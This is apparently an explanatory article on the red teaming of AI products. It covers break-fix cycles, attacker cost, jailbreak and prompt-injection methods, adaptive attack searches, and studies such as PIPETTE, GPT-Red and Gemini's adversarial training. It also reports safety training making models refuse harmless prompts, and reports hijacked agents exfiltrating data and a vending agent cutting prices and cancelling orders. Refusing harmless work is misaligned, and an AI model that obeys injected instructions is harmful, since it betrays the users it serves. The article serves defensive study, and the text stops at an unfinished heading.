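# Break-Fix Cycles and Attacker Cost in the Red Teaming of AI Products

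## What break-fix cycles are and why the stated aim is attacker cost

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system for its maker, or with its maker's consent, to find failures before others do. Microsoft has had a team doing this since 2018. In January 2025 the team published eight lessons from attacking more than 100 generative AI products, the eighth of which is that "the work of securing AI systems will never be complete". If no product can be made unbreakable, a company needs another standard for judging its security work, and Microsoft uses an economic one.

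The argument comes from ordinary computer security. People make mistakes and a well-funded attacker can keep trying, so every system has a way in. Microsoft writes that a defender can still deter attackers by raising the cost of an attack "beyond the value that would be gained", and its red team adds that the cost should ideally be well beyond that value. Attacker cost covers time, money, skill and the risk of getting caught. Robustness, the degree to which a system keeps behaving as intended under attack, is worth having even when it is incomplete, because getting past it adds to the attacker's cost.

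The red team contrasted this view with the hope, which it found in the launch letter of the startup Safe Superintelligence, that engineering breakthroughs alone could solve AI safety. It argued that technical advances would help, but so would economics, break-fix cycles and regulation. Economics supplies the target, which is to raise the attacker's cost. Break-fix cycles are the engineering method for getting closer to that target. Red teamers find failures, developers mitigate them, and the red teamers attack the changed system again, repeating the cycle until the system withstands a wide range of attacks. Regulation can oblige a whole industry to follow strict security practices, and laws against the attacks themselves add legal risk to the attacker's costs.

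In early 2025, the red team judged that jailbreaking most models was cheap and that this was why real attackers rarely used expensive methods. It also doubted that training could ever prevent jailbreaks entirely, citing a theoretical result that a long enough prompt will draw out any output a model has some chance of producing.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot might refuse to write a message that would trick a pensioner out of their bank details, but write it when the user asks for it as dialogue for a crime novel. Jailbreaks can also use images. Microsoft's red team laid text over an image and got a model to explain how to commit identity theft. Universal jailbreaks are the most valuable to an attacker because a single method, once found, works across a whole range of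 prohibited requests.

In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in something the AI system will read, such as an email or a web page, and these instructions divert the system from the user's task. In an example from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a user asks an assistant to summarize unread email, and one message, sent by an attacker, contains instructions to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. The assistant receives the user's request and the attacker's email as one body of text and cannot reliably tell which part has authority. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the use of deception to manipulate people, more than blunt commands to ignore the user.

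The two attacks also put different burdens on the attacker. A jailbreaker sees each refusal and can adjust the next request immediately. Someone who plants an instruction in an email first has to get the assistant to read it and, if it fails, may never find out why.

### One round, step by step

Suppose a company is about to release an email assistant like the one in OpenAI's example. Its red team starts by defining the scope, which covers what the assistant can do, who might attack it, and what would count as a failure. Much of this depends on context. In Microsoft's comparison, a model that makes things up is a danger when it summarizes patient records but only a nuisance when it helps with creative writing. The email assistant can read mail, open attachments and send messages, and an attacker would most like to control what it sends.

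The team then attacks the product, both manually and with automated red teaming, in which software, usually another language model, generates attacks and improves them. In Microsoft's experience, fairly simple attacks on a whole product are more likely to succeed than complex algorithms aimed only at the model inside it.

When an attack works, the team records the text it used, the version of the system, what the assistant did and how many tries it took. The number of tries matters because a language model's output varies, so the same email may hijack the assistant once and fail the next time. Engineers can usually reproduce an ordinary software flaw on demand and identify its cause. With a language model, the red team knows that an input worked but often can't tell how likely it is to work again, why it worked, or which other wordings would work.

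The team then does severity triage, sorting its findings by how bad and how likely they are so that it can decide what developers fix first. Severity can vary widely. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, lists five malicious tasks it tried to make an AI agent carry out. The mildest was sending an innocuous email to a stranger, and the worst was emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand. CAISI advises taking data theft seriously even when the attack seldom succeeds.

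Developers then mitigate the failure, which means making any change that stops it or limits its harm. They might use adversarial training, in which the model is trained on example attacks paired with the desired responses, or add a guardrail classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. They might also limit the assistant's permissions so that it needs approval before writing to a new address, or monitor it for odd behavior. Some repairs have nothing to do with AI. Microsoft's red team found that a video-processing product was running an outdated component that could let a malicious file reach internal systems. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network.

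The red team then attacks again, and it should vary the attack because a developer may have blocked one wording but not similar ones. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) shows how far this step has become routine engineering. RAMPART is an open-source framework that engineers use to turn a red-team finding into an automated test, which runs on every later change to the product to catch old failures that return. Because the assistant's behavior varies, engineers can run the same test many times and set a passing threshold, such as requiring an action to be safe in at least 80% of runs.

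Last, the team looks for faults that the fix itself caused. An assistant that has learned to distrust instructions in email may start ignoring a colleague's legitimate request to return a signed form. Microsoft had a similar problem with Phi-3, a family of small language models that it trained over several break-fix rounds. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) reports that the models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The team adds such side effects to its list of faults, and the next round can begin.

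One weakness of the procedure is that the red team finds problems when the product is already largely built. Microsoft says the most expensive safety failures almost always go back to design decisions that nobody questioned early enough, such as giving an agent a tool without working through what could go wrong. Clarity, the companion to RAMPART, takes engineers through questions about such decisions before they write any code.

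### Purple teaming

A single round of red teaming ends with a fix that has barely been tested against attacks. Microsoft's red team suggested that purple teaming, in which attack and defense work together continuously, may raise attacker cost more than a single round does, because mitigations can introduce new risks that someone has to look for. The team offered this as a judgment and reported no experiment comparing the two approaches.

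The name "purple teaming" comes from mixing red teams, who attack, with blue teams, who defend. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Meta named its AI safety project Purple Llama for the same reason. The term is used loosely in AI. Microsoft elsewhere treats it as another name for repeated rounds of red teaming, measurement and mitigation, which makes purple teaming hard to distinguish from a fast break-fix cycle.

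Banking has a stricter version. Under the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025), part of its framework for staged attacks on financial firms, the red team first attacks in secret for at least twelve weeks. Purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders go over what happened and try what they had no chance to try before, normally comes afterwards. It is used during the secret phase only as a last resort, when the test could not otherwise continue. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which follows the same framework, explains that tests are kept secret because staff who know about them are likely to be more alert than usual, which alters the outcome.

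Cooperation makes the exercise somewhat less realistic. In AI work, the comparable danger is that developers who see every attack as it arrives will fix little beyond those attacks. A red team can guard against this by holding some attacks back until the fix is in place, or by writing new ones to test the fix.

### Static and adaptive attacks

How much a retest reveals depends on whether the red team uses static or adaptive attacks. A static attack is fixed in advance, without regard to the defense. An adaptive attack is changed in response to the defense until it works or the attacker's budget runs out.

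CAISI measured the difference on an agent running the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces built at ETH Zurich, in which the agent encounters planted instructions while performing an ordinary task. The new Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor had, and the strongest known attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. CAISI then worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks specifically against this model. They developed the attacks on some of the tasks in one workplace and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases, and the new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces.

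The levels were measured on a 2024 model and reveal little about current ones, but the gap is instructive. Anyone who had rerun only the old attacks would have correctly reported a large improvement without knowing how little work it took to undo it. Google DeepMind saw the same pattern with its Gemini models. Defenses that did well against basic attacks became much less effective once the attacks adapted, and *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) concludes that testing only against static attacks gives a false sense of security.

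### What an attack success rate measures

The usual measure in this field is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which an attack achieves its goal. These two shares can differ greatly. Suppose a red team sends an assistant 50 different malicious emails, ten times each, and ten of the 500 attempts succeed, each with a different email. The attack success rate can correctly be reported as 2% by attempts or 20% by test cases.

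Attempts matter because an attacker usually needs to succeed only once. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 1% and 100 tries, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 69th try. If a mitigation lowers *p* to 0.1%, 100 tries produce at least one success only about 10% of the time, and the attacker needs roughly 1,000 tries to get back to 63%. The drop in *p* is less than one percentage point, but it multiplies the attacker's work by ten, which is the kind of burden defenders should impose under the economic argument. The formula also applies to pass thresholds. An assistant that is safe in exactly 80% of runs would fail at least once in ten independent tries about 89% of the time.

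Real tries are not independent. If a model is immune to an attack, the hundredth try will fail like the first. An attacker who learns from failures does better with each try, and a defender who notices the failures and blocks the account makes later tries useless.

CAISI's figures show how far off the simple formula can be. Its five malicious tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt each, and 80% of the time after 25 attempts. If every attempt were independent and had a 57% chance of success, all 25 would fail less than once in a billion times, so the formula predicts a success rate of almost 100%. The most likely explanation is that the average mixes easy cases with nearly hopeless ones. For illustration, if an attack worked 71% of the time on four cases in five and never on the fifth, it would succeed 57% of the time overall with one attempt and 80% with 25, matching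 CAISI's averages. The actual results were surely messier, but CAISI does report that success varied widely from task to task. Defenders will therefore underestimate a patient attacker if they rely on a single-attempt figure, and overestimate one if they apply the formula to an average.

### The same aim at other companies, and what it leaves open

OpenAI and Google share Microsoft's position. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that it intends to "continuously raise the cost of exploitation". Google DeepMind said in May 2025 that no model is completely immune and that its goal is to make attacks "much harder, costlier, and more complex". Google expects its layers of defense to push attackers toward methods that either require more resources or are easier to detect.

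Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind attached a cost figure to these statements, and it isn't obvious what the figure would be. A cost that deters a bored teenager may not deter a criminal group that expects to get into bank accounts, so "more than the attack is worth" means something different to each. The cost also depends on whether the attacker is finding an attack or copying one. The person who discovers a universal jailbreak may spend weeks on it, while everyone who reads about it afterwards spends a few minutes.

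Attacker cost is also hard to measure. Red teams mostly report success rates, which can be turned into costs only if someone also records the number of attempts, the hours of skilled work or the money spent. Any estimate will become outdated, because each fix raises the cost while better automated attackers, which outsiders can build as well as companies, lower it. Microsoft's red team optimistically expected prompt injection to become like the buffer overflow, an old class of software flaw that engineers have largely contained but not eliminated.

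## Phi-3 and later experiments in training a model over repeated rounds

Microsoft's example of a break-fix cycle is Phi-3, a family of models it released in April 2024. The smallest had 3.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and could run on a phone. These models are very weak by the standards of late 2026, but the case still shows how Microsoft ran the cycle and what it measured.

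According to *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, each round had five stages. Developers assembled safety data from public datasets and new examples that addressed the red team's earlier findings. They trained the model on this data mixed with ordinary examples, partly by having it imitate good answers and partly by showing it pairs of answers in which one was better. They ran benchmarks on several versions and picked the best as release candidates. The red team, which worked independently of the developers, then attacked those candidates. Finally, the benchmark scores and the red team's findings were used to list weaknesses to address in the next round.

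The red team imitated attackers at two levels of skill, both below expert. The low-skilled attacker was an ordinary chatbot user who simply asks for harmful content, either in one message or over several turns, with GPT-4 simulating the user. The intermediate attacker tried to get around the model's training by disguising requests in simple codes, using public jailbreaks, or starting with innocuous questions and escalating gradually. Red teamers ran the gradual conversations by hand.

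Microsoft tested the models on a set of the red team's prompts before and after "several rounds" of the cycle, and harmful content fell by 75% on average. Two measurements can't show whether the last round helped as much as the first. The attacks were also static, and they came from the same team whose findings had guided the repairs. In a separate test that used simulated jailbreak conversations, the finished Phi-3 models were level with or slightly ahead of four other small models of the time, including Microsoft's own Phi-2. The Phi-3 models gave a harmful answer in 10.7% to 12.3% of cases, compared with 11.4% to 15.6% for the others.

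Phi-3.5 followed in August 2024, and fluent speakers tested one version of it in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. In all four languages, it usually refused direct requests and resisted well-known jailbreaks, but it produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech when the testers drew it into role-play over several turns. This weakness was unsurprising because the red team had already tried gradual persuasion on Phi-3, but training had not removed it.

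### Training the attacker as well

Meta had tried to automate both sides of the cycle in *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which started with two copies of a 65-billion-parameter model and trained them in turn, one to attack and the other to answer safely. In each round, the attacker wrote variations on prompts that had worked in the previous round, and the target answered them. Two scoring models rated the answers for safety and helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers became training examples for the attacker, and answers that scored well on both counts became training examples for the target.

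After four rounds, the rate of unsafe answers had fallen by up to 84.7% as measured by automated scoring, but by 53.7% as judged by human raters. Meta had used the same kind of automated scoring to choose the training examples, so the target model may have learned to get good scores as well as to be safe.

In the first round, so few of the target's answers were good enough to train on that the researchers added a written safety instruction to get better ones. By the last round, the target's safety on the attacker's new prompts had nearly stopped changing. The target may have become robust, or the attacker may have stopped producing new kinds of attack, since Meta had trained it to write prompts resembling those that had already worked, usually on the same topic and in the same style.

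### Self-play

In self-play, the attacker and the defender learn at the same time through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different behaviors and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Once the defender learns to resist an attack, that attack stops earning a reward, so the attacker has to look for another.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a single model play both attacker and defender. As attacker, it rewrote plain requests, disguising harmful ones and making harmless ones look suspicious. The attacker won if the defender gave a harmful answer or refused a harmless request, so the defender couldn't win by refusing everything.

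The researchers compared self-play with training only one side. When an attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used a single tactic, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% in self-play. The defender also improved more with self-play. On a set of disguised harmful requests, the open model Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers to 74% of prompts before the extra training, 51% after training against fixed attacks, and 37% after self-play.

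Adaptive attackers still succeeded in some cases after self-play. One method, which repeatedly rewrites a single prompt, succeeded on 22% of test cases against the original 14B model and on 11% after self-play. Another method plans a whole conversation, and its success rate fell only from 76% to 66%. Self-play probably did less to prepare the model for long conversations because the game consists of one message and one reply.

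Liu and colleagues also proved that if self-play reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone, the defender would give every prompt an answer that the scoring model counts as safe. The proof assumes that the scoring model gives the defender zero for a refusal and a negative score for an unsafe answer. The defender can then guarantee itself zero by always refusing, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least zero. If any prompt scored below zero, the attacker would switch to it, and the game would not be at equilibrium. Actual training may never reach the equilibrium, though, and a model that loses 66% of planned conversations is far from it.

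OpenAI has run the largest experiment of this kind. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacker with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent production model. GPT-Red mostly writes prompt injections. It controls one piece of content that the defender will read, such as an email or a search result, and can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final one.

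In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The researchers then trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses, which gave it an incentive to find what worked against each. To check this, they replayed attacks that had worked on one of nine defenders against the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them.

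OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model in July 2026. It trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks, then tested it on the stronger half and on some kinds of task that the model had never seen in this training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. OpenAI also recreated a 2025 prompt injection competition, in which fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that in the same competition GPT-Red broke the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers.

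GPT-Red had finished its own training before OpenAI used it on GPT-5.6, so although it could adjust its messages during the tests, it had never trained against that model. Training a new attacker against GPT-5.6, the next round of the cycle, would be a harder test. The results are also more informative about prompt injection than about jailbreaks, on which GPT-Red had less training.

### When a larger haul gives a worse result

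Attackers that settle on one trick are a problem for any company that trains its model on its red team's findings. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a November study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm, tested the expectation that a red team that finds more attacks produces a more robust model.

PISmith and RL-Hammer are existing attack tools that each train a language model to write prompt injections. In the experiment, both tools attacked an agent running Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 simulated tasks. PISmith hijacked the agent at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer did so on 33.39% of the tasks and produced 4,282 successful injections.

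The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each set of attacks, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the injected one. They tested both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using three attacks that were absent from both copies' training. One attack was static, and the other two were adaptive and could make about 250 attempts per task. The copy trained on PISmith's larger set did worse. The most successful of the three attacks hijacked it on 19 of the 40 tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 (27.5%) for the other copy.

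He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates recorded examples of good behavior. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful attack hijacked each retrained model. The last column covers PIPETTE, the researchers' own method.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
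|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's attack set gave the worse result in three of the four setups. A trade press account, Zorz (2026), *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, carried the summary that training on more attacks "left agents easier to hijack", which is too strong. Three of the four differences amount to one or two tasks. On Llama the two sets were nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so those rows are weak evidence about the effect of a larger set. On Qwen, where PISmith's set was much larger, it did clearly worse under one training method and slightly better under the other. Even the gap between 19 and 11 could be luck, since a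 standard significance test that treats the two results as independent samples suggests that two equally robust models would differ by that much about one time in ten. The evidence does support the researchers' more careful claim that finding more attacks doesn't guarantee a more robust model.

### Counting techniques instead of attacks

Their proposed explanation is that the collected attacks include many near-duplicates. PISmith's 7,132 injections came from 385 tasks, or about 19 per task. Reinforcement learning rewards success, so an attacker that finds one working trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, can maximize its reward by using it everywhere. Both tools had some incentive for variety, but it applied to the wording, so an attacker can satisfy it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of rewordings may learn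 to resist one technique and remain vulnerable to others.

To test this, the researchers needed a way to count techniques. They had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details of the particular task. Software turned each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings got similar numbers. It then looked for 32 basic techniques from which it could approximately rebuild all the descriptions, using only a few techniques for each. If the columns of a matrix *X* are the descriptions, the columns of *D* are the basic techniques, and *Γ* records how much of each technique goes into each description, the software chooses *D* and *Γ* to minimize

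½‖*X* − *DΓ*‖² + *α*‖*Γ*‖₁

The first term is the error in rebuilding the descriptions. The second penalizes using many techniques at once, with weight *α*. The result is a dictionary of techniques. Another language model then grades how fully the dictionary explains a new attack, from 0 (quite new) to 1 (entirely familiar).

The researchers built dictionaries from each tool's attacks at successive points in its run and scored how well these explained the static attack from the tests, which the tools had never been shown. If a tool kept discovering relevant techniques, its score should have kept rising. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.20. PISmith's score stagnated or drifted down early in the run, even as the tool kept collecting successful attacks.

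PIPETTE builds this score into the attacker's reward. Besides the usual reward for success, the attacker gets a bonus of

*s* × (1 − *E*)

where *s* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't, and *E* is the score for how well the dictionary explains the attack. A successful rewording with an *E* of 0.9 earns a bonus of 0.1, while a successful new technique with an *E* of 0.2 earns 0.8. A failed attack earns no bonus however original it is, so the attacker gains nothing by writing novel gibberish. The software updates the dictionary every 25 training steps and keeps the old entries. A new technique therefore soon loses its bonus, and the attacker can't earn it back by returning to an old one.

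With this bonus, the score on Qwen3-4B rose to about 0.60. PIPETTE also hijacked the agent on 70.54% of tasks, more than PISmith did, and training on its attacks gave the best result in all four setups. The variety of the attacks is a plausible reason, but the two tools' sets of attacks also differed in size and in how they were sampled. He and colleagues do not claim that a lack of variety was the only cause of the earlier problem.

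Google appears to use a similar incentive. *AutoPI* (2026), another study of automated prompt injection, reports that the red teaming of Gemini 4 rewards new manipulation techniques, but Google has not published a list of techniques or said how many it covers. There is also no shared list that outsiders could use to compare companies' coverage.

### How well PIPETTE's defense held up

PIPETTE also changes how the defender trains, because an agent can easily become safer by losing its ability to do ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before defensive training and only 15% after supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks. Reinforcement learning reduced task completion less, but a single pass-or-fail reward for a long task doesn't show which step went wrong.

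PIPETTE trains the agent to check what it reads for injections, which are attempts to redirect it, and to check that each planned action serves the user's request. It also gives feedback on each token, a word or part of a word, that the agent writes. The software compares how likely the token would be if the agent were told to ignore the injection and if it were told to obey. It raises the reward for tokens that better fit ignoring the injection and lowers it for those that better fit obeying. After this training, Llama completed 41% of ordinary tasks.

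PIPETTE training cut the average share of AgentDojo cases in which five static attacks hijacked Qwen3-4B from 33% to 0.5%. The adaptive tests used other models. Before training, the stronger of the two adaptive attacks hijacked Qwen3.6-27B on 28 of the 40 tasks and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on 37. After training, it hijacked them on two and four tasks, respectively. An earlier defense, SecOPD, showed the same kind of gap between static and adaptive attacks that CAISI had found. On Qwen3.6-27B, static attacks succeeded in an average of roughly 0.5% of cases against either defense, but the adaptive attack hijacked the SecOPD model on 12 of the 40 tasks.

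The researchers picked those 40 tasks because static attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The results are therefore a stress test and don't estimate how often an agent would fail in general use. The attacks also relied on a small model to write the injections and gave up after about 250 attempts. An attacker's old budget is usually no longer enough, but nobody knows how much larger it would need to be. The largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters, and nobody had checked the language model's grading of techniques against human judgment.

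PIPETTE also runs only one round. It attacks the original model and then trains it, but doesn't attack the retrained model, so it can't reveal weaknesses that appear only after training. He et al. suspect that a second round would be hard to start, because the attacker learns from successful attacks and might have too few against the hardened model.

### Laboratory experiments and products in use

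The main advantage of these experiments is that researchers can control the conditions. Liu and colleagues could hold the attacker fixed and see what the defender lost, and He and colleagues could train the same model on three collections of attacks. OpenAI's comparison between GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.1 is much harder to interpret, because adding GPT-Red's attacks was only one of many changes the company made between those models. Experimenters can also count every attempt, including the failures.

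Testing an attack on a product in use can show whether it works outside a simulation. OpenAI had GPT-Red practice on a simulated copy of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and got it to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

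Products also have protections that most experiments leave out, such as filters and limits on what an agent may do. Wallace and colleagues point out that their competition test omitted such protections, so its success rates are higher than a real attacker would achieve. Real attackers also choose their own targets and may use techniques that nobody thought to simulate. The company can count only the attacks it notices, and it may never learn of others.

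## Gemini: automated attacks on successive versions

Google DeepMind runs the same automated attacks against successive versions of its Gemini models, which shows how the break-fix cycle works in a large commercial product. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, which the company published in May 2025, covers the step from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5. Google has since replaced both models, but the paper is still useful because the researchers recorded how much effort the attacks took as well as how often they worked, and generated new attacks against the repaired model instead of only replaying those that had prompted the repair.

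### The test

The test covers one kind of prompt injection. A simulated user talks to an assistant that has tools, such as ones for reading and sending email, and mentions something private, such as a passport number. The user then makes an ordinary request, such as asking for a summary of the latest email. The attacker wrote that email, which contains instructions to send the attacker the private information. In another version of the test, the instructions are in a calendar entry.

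The attack succeeds if the assistant makes a tool call that sends the information out, and fails if the assistant only summarizes the email. Scoring is simple because software can check whether the passport number appears in an outgoing message, so nobody has to judge how harmful an answer is.

The attacker controls the email and nothing else. As Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains, the attacker doesn't know what the user and the assistant have been discussing, so a good injection has to work across many different conversations. The attacker's objective is to find the text *t* that maximizes

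E₍*h* ∼ *H*₎ [ Pr( *M*(*h*, *t*) sends *s*(*h*) to the attacker ) ]

Here *h* is a conversation drawn from *H*, the range of conversations users might have, *s*(*h*) is the private information in it, and *M*(*h*, *t*) is what the model does when it reads the attacker's text *t* during that conversation. The expression is the chance of a leak, averaged over conversations. An injection that gets the assistant to find and send whatever is sensitive would therefore score higher than one that works only on users who have mentioned a passport.

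An attack success rate of 70% therefore means that a finished injection steals the data in 70% of the test conversations in which the assistant reads it. Earlier failed drafts don't affect the rate, but they count toward the number of queries the attacker made to the model while developing the injection.

### Four ways of searching for an injection

Google DeepMind used four automated methods. In the first, called actor-critic, a language model drafts an injection and the system under attack returns a score for how likely the draft is to succeed. The attacking model revises the draft based on the score and repeats this until an injection works.

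Beam search begins with a blunt request for the data, adds random fragments of text to the end, and keeps only those that raise the probability of success. The result may look like gibberish to a person, because the search selects fragments only for their effect on the model's probabilities.

Google adapted tree search from a published jailbreak method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning. A language model writes several variations on an injection, and the search drops the weak ones and branches again from the strong ones. The last, simpler method gives a language model injections that have already worked and has it generate more.

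Actor-critic and beam search rely on probabilities from inside the target system, which an outsider attacking a finished product usually can't see. Tree search needs only the text the system produces, so it is closer to what a criminal could do. All four methods require trying one draft after another, which an attacker can do by opening an account with the same assistant and practicing there.

### Gemini 2.0 without defenses

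In every setting the researchers tried, at least one of the methods produced attacks that succeeded against Gemini 2.0 on more than 70% of test cases. A highly successful attack cost less than $10 to develop.

That is the price of running a search with existing software, and the attacker can spread it over every victim. If an attacker spends $10 on an injection that works 70% of the time and gets 1,000 assistants to read it, each theft costs less than one and a half cents, leaving aside the cost of sending the emails. The attack would be profitable even if a passport number were worth very little.

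The researchers also tried defenses that can be added around a model without retraining it. Google DeepMind named two, spotlighting and self-reflection, that lost much of their effect against adaptive attacks. Spotlighting marks text from outside sources so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. Self-reflection has the model review its own behavior for signs that someone has manipulated it.

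The adaptive attack did at least as well as the static one in 16 of 24 pairings. It did worse in the other eight, although an attacker who takes the defense into account should do no worse than one who ignores it. Each search has a limited budget and involves some luck, and a defense can make the search itself harder, so a new search may end with a weaker injection than the old one. A real attacker would keep both injections and use whichever worked better, so these eight cases are a reason for a red team to run both attacks and judge the defense by the more successful one.

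### Training Gemini 2.5

Google DeepMind then used the attacks for adversarial training. The automated red team generated effective injections in a large set of realistic scenarios, each with a user's request and sensitive information to steal. The developers paired these scenarios with the correct response, which was to carry out the user's request and ignore the planted instruction. They fine-tuned Gemini on the pairs, and the red team then generated new attacks against the resulting model.

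The choice of desired response matters because if developers trained the assistant to refuse whenever it saw something suspicious, an attacker could disable it by sending suspicious emails. An assistant that ignores the injection and still summarizes the email is safe and useful. Google DeepMind reported that the training had no significant effect on Gemini's performance on normal tasks, unlike the fine-tuning that badly damaged Llama-3.1-8B.

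The table compares the main results before and after training. The last two rows include a further defense, a warning added to the model's instructions.

| Model and defense | Test | Attack success rate (share of test cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0, no defense | Attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5, adversarially trained | The same attacks, replayed | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5, adversarially trained | A new adaptive attack, calendar scenario | 94.6% |
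| Gemini 2.0 | With the added warning | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5, adversarially trained | With the added warning | 6.2% |

The first two rows show the break-fix cycle working against known attacks. The developers trained the new model to resist the attacks that had beaten the old one, which stopped about four-fifths of the thefts. In the third row, the researchers let an attack adapt to Gemini 2.5, and it stole the data in nearly every calendar test. CAISI's experiment with Claude showed the same pattern.

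Gemini 2.5 arguably had an advantage in this test that Claude did not have in CAISI's, because Google had trained it on attacks from the same automated system that later attacked it. In the calendar scenario, one of that system's methods still found wording that the training hadn't covered. Methods that Google's system doesn't use might be even more effective.

### What the average conceals

Google DeepMind reported that training reduced the attack success rate by an average of 47%. This figure appears to be in percentage points, since the six falls in the researchers' comparison of the two models average 47.2 points. A fall from 92% to 18%, for instance, is 74 percentage points but a reduction of 80% relative to the starting level.

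An average like this can be a fair measure of progress in training, but it is a poor guide to the difficulty an attacker faces. An attacker with several methods will use the one that works best, so the relevant figure is the highest success rate, not the mean. An attack that still succeeds 94.6% of the time can have fallen by at most 5.4 points, and larger falls in the success rates of other attacks don't hinder anyone who knows about it.

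The number of queries shows more directly whether the attacker's cost went up. If training had made Gemini 2.5 harder to break in general, the searches should have needed more queries to find a working injection. The researchers found no consistent rise, even for some attacks that became less successful.

In the earlier example, with 1,000 assistants reading the email and $10 spent on the search, a fall in the success rate to 18% raises the cost of each theft to between five and six cents. If a new search at the same price restores the rate to 94.6%, the cost drops to about one cent. Either amount is trivial compared with the value of a stolen identity document. The risk of detection may be the larger deterrent at 18%, since the attacker would need to reach about four times as many people to match the original 700 thefts, and each extra email gives Google another chance to notice.

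The training was still useful because it stopped most uses of the old attacks, and many attackers copy what others have found. An attacker who has to run a new search after every model update also has more work than one who can use the same email for years. But the gain lasts only until someone runs that search, which took little time or money in these tests.

### A warning that may be too well fitted

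The simplest defense in the table, a written warning telling the model to beware of instructions in the material it reads, worked surprisingly well. Adding it to Gemini 2.0, which had no adversarial training, lowered the attack success rate to 10.8%. With the same warning, the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 had a rate of 6.2%, so the training stopped about two-fifths of the attacks that still succeeded against Gemini 2.0.

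*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* cautions that the warning may be overfitted, working better against the attacks in the test than against attacks in general. Any defense of this type carries that risk. The test always involves stealing private information through a tool, and a warning written with that in mind could do less against an injection that tries to delete a file or alter a summary. Companies also find it hard to keep such instructions secret, and an attacker who knows the wording can search for injections that get around it.

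Even so, developers can rewrite a warning in minutes, while retraining a model takes far longer. Warnings are therefore useful when attacks keep changing, provided that developers test each new version of the warning against adaptive attacks and don't rely on the first version's score.

### Better models that are easier to attack

The researchers also found that models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack. This makes sense because an injection is itself an instruction, and developers work hard to make models carry out complicated instructions accurately. For an attack to steal a passport number, the assistant has to find the number in a long conversation, write a message containing it and call the right tool with the right address. A weaker model might get one of these steps wrong and leak nothing.

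A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a model's incompetence as much as its robustness, and some of the protection from incompetence disappears when the model improves. Developers also can't assume that a more capable version will be safer. They have to train the model to recognize whose instructions to follow, and then test whether it does. The finding comes from one company's models and one kind of attack, and public hijacking contests have since compared many more.

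### Defenses outside the model

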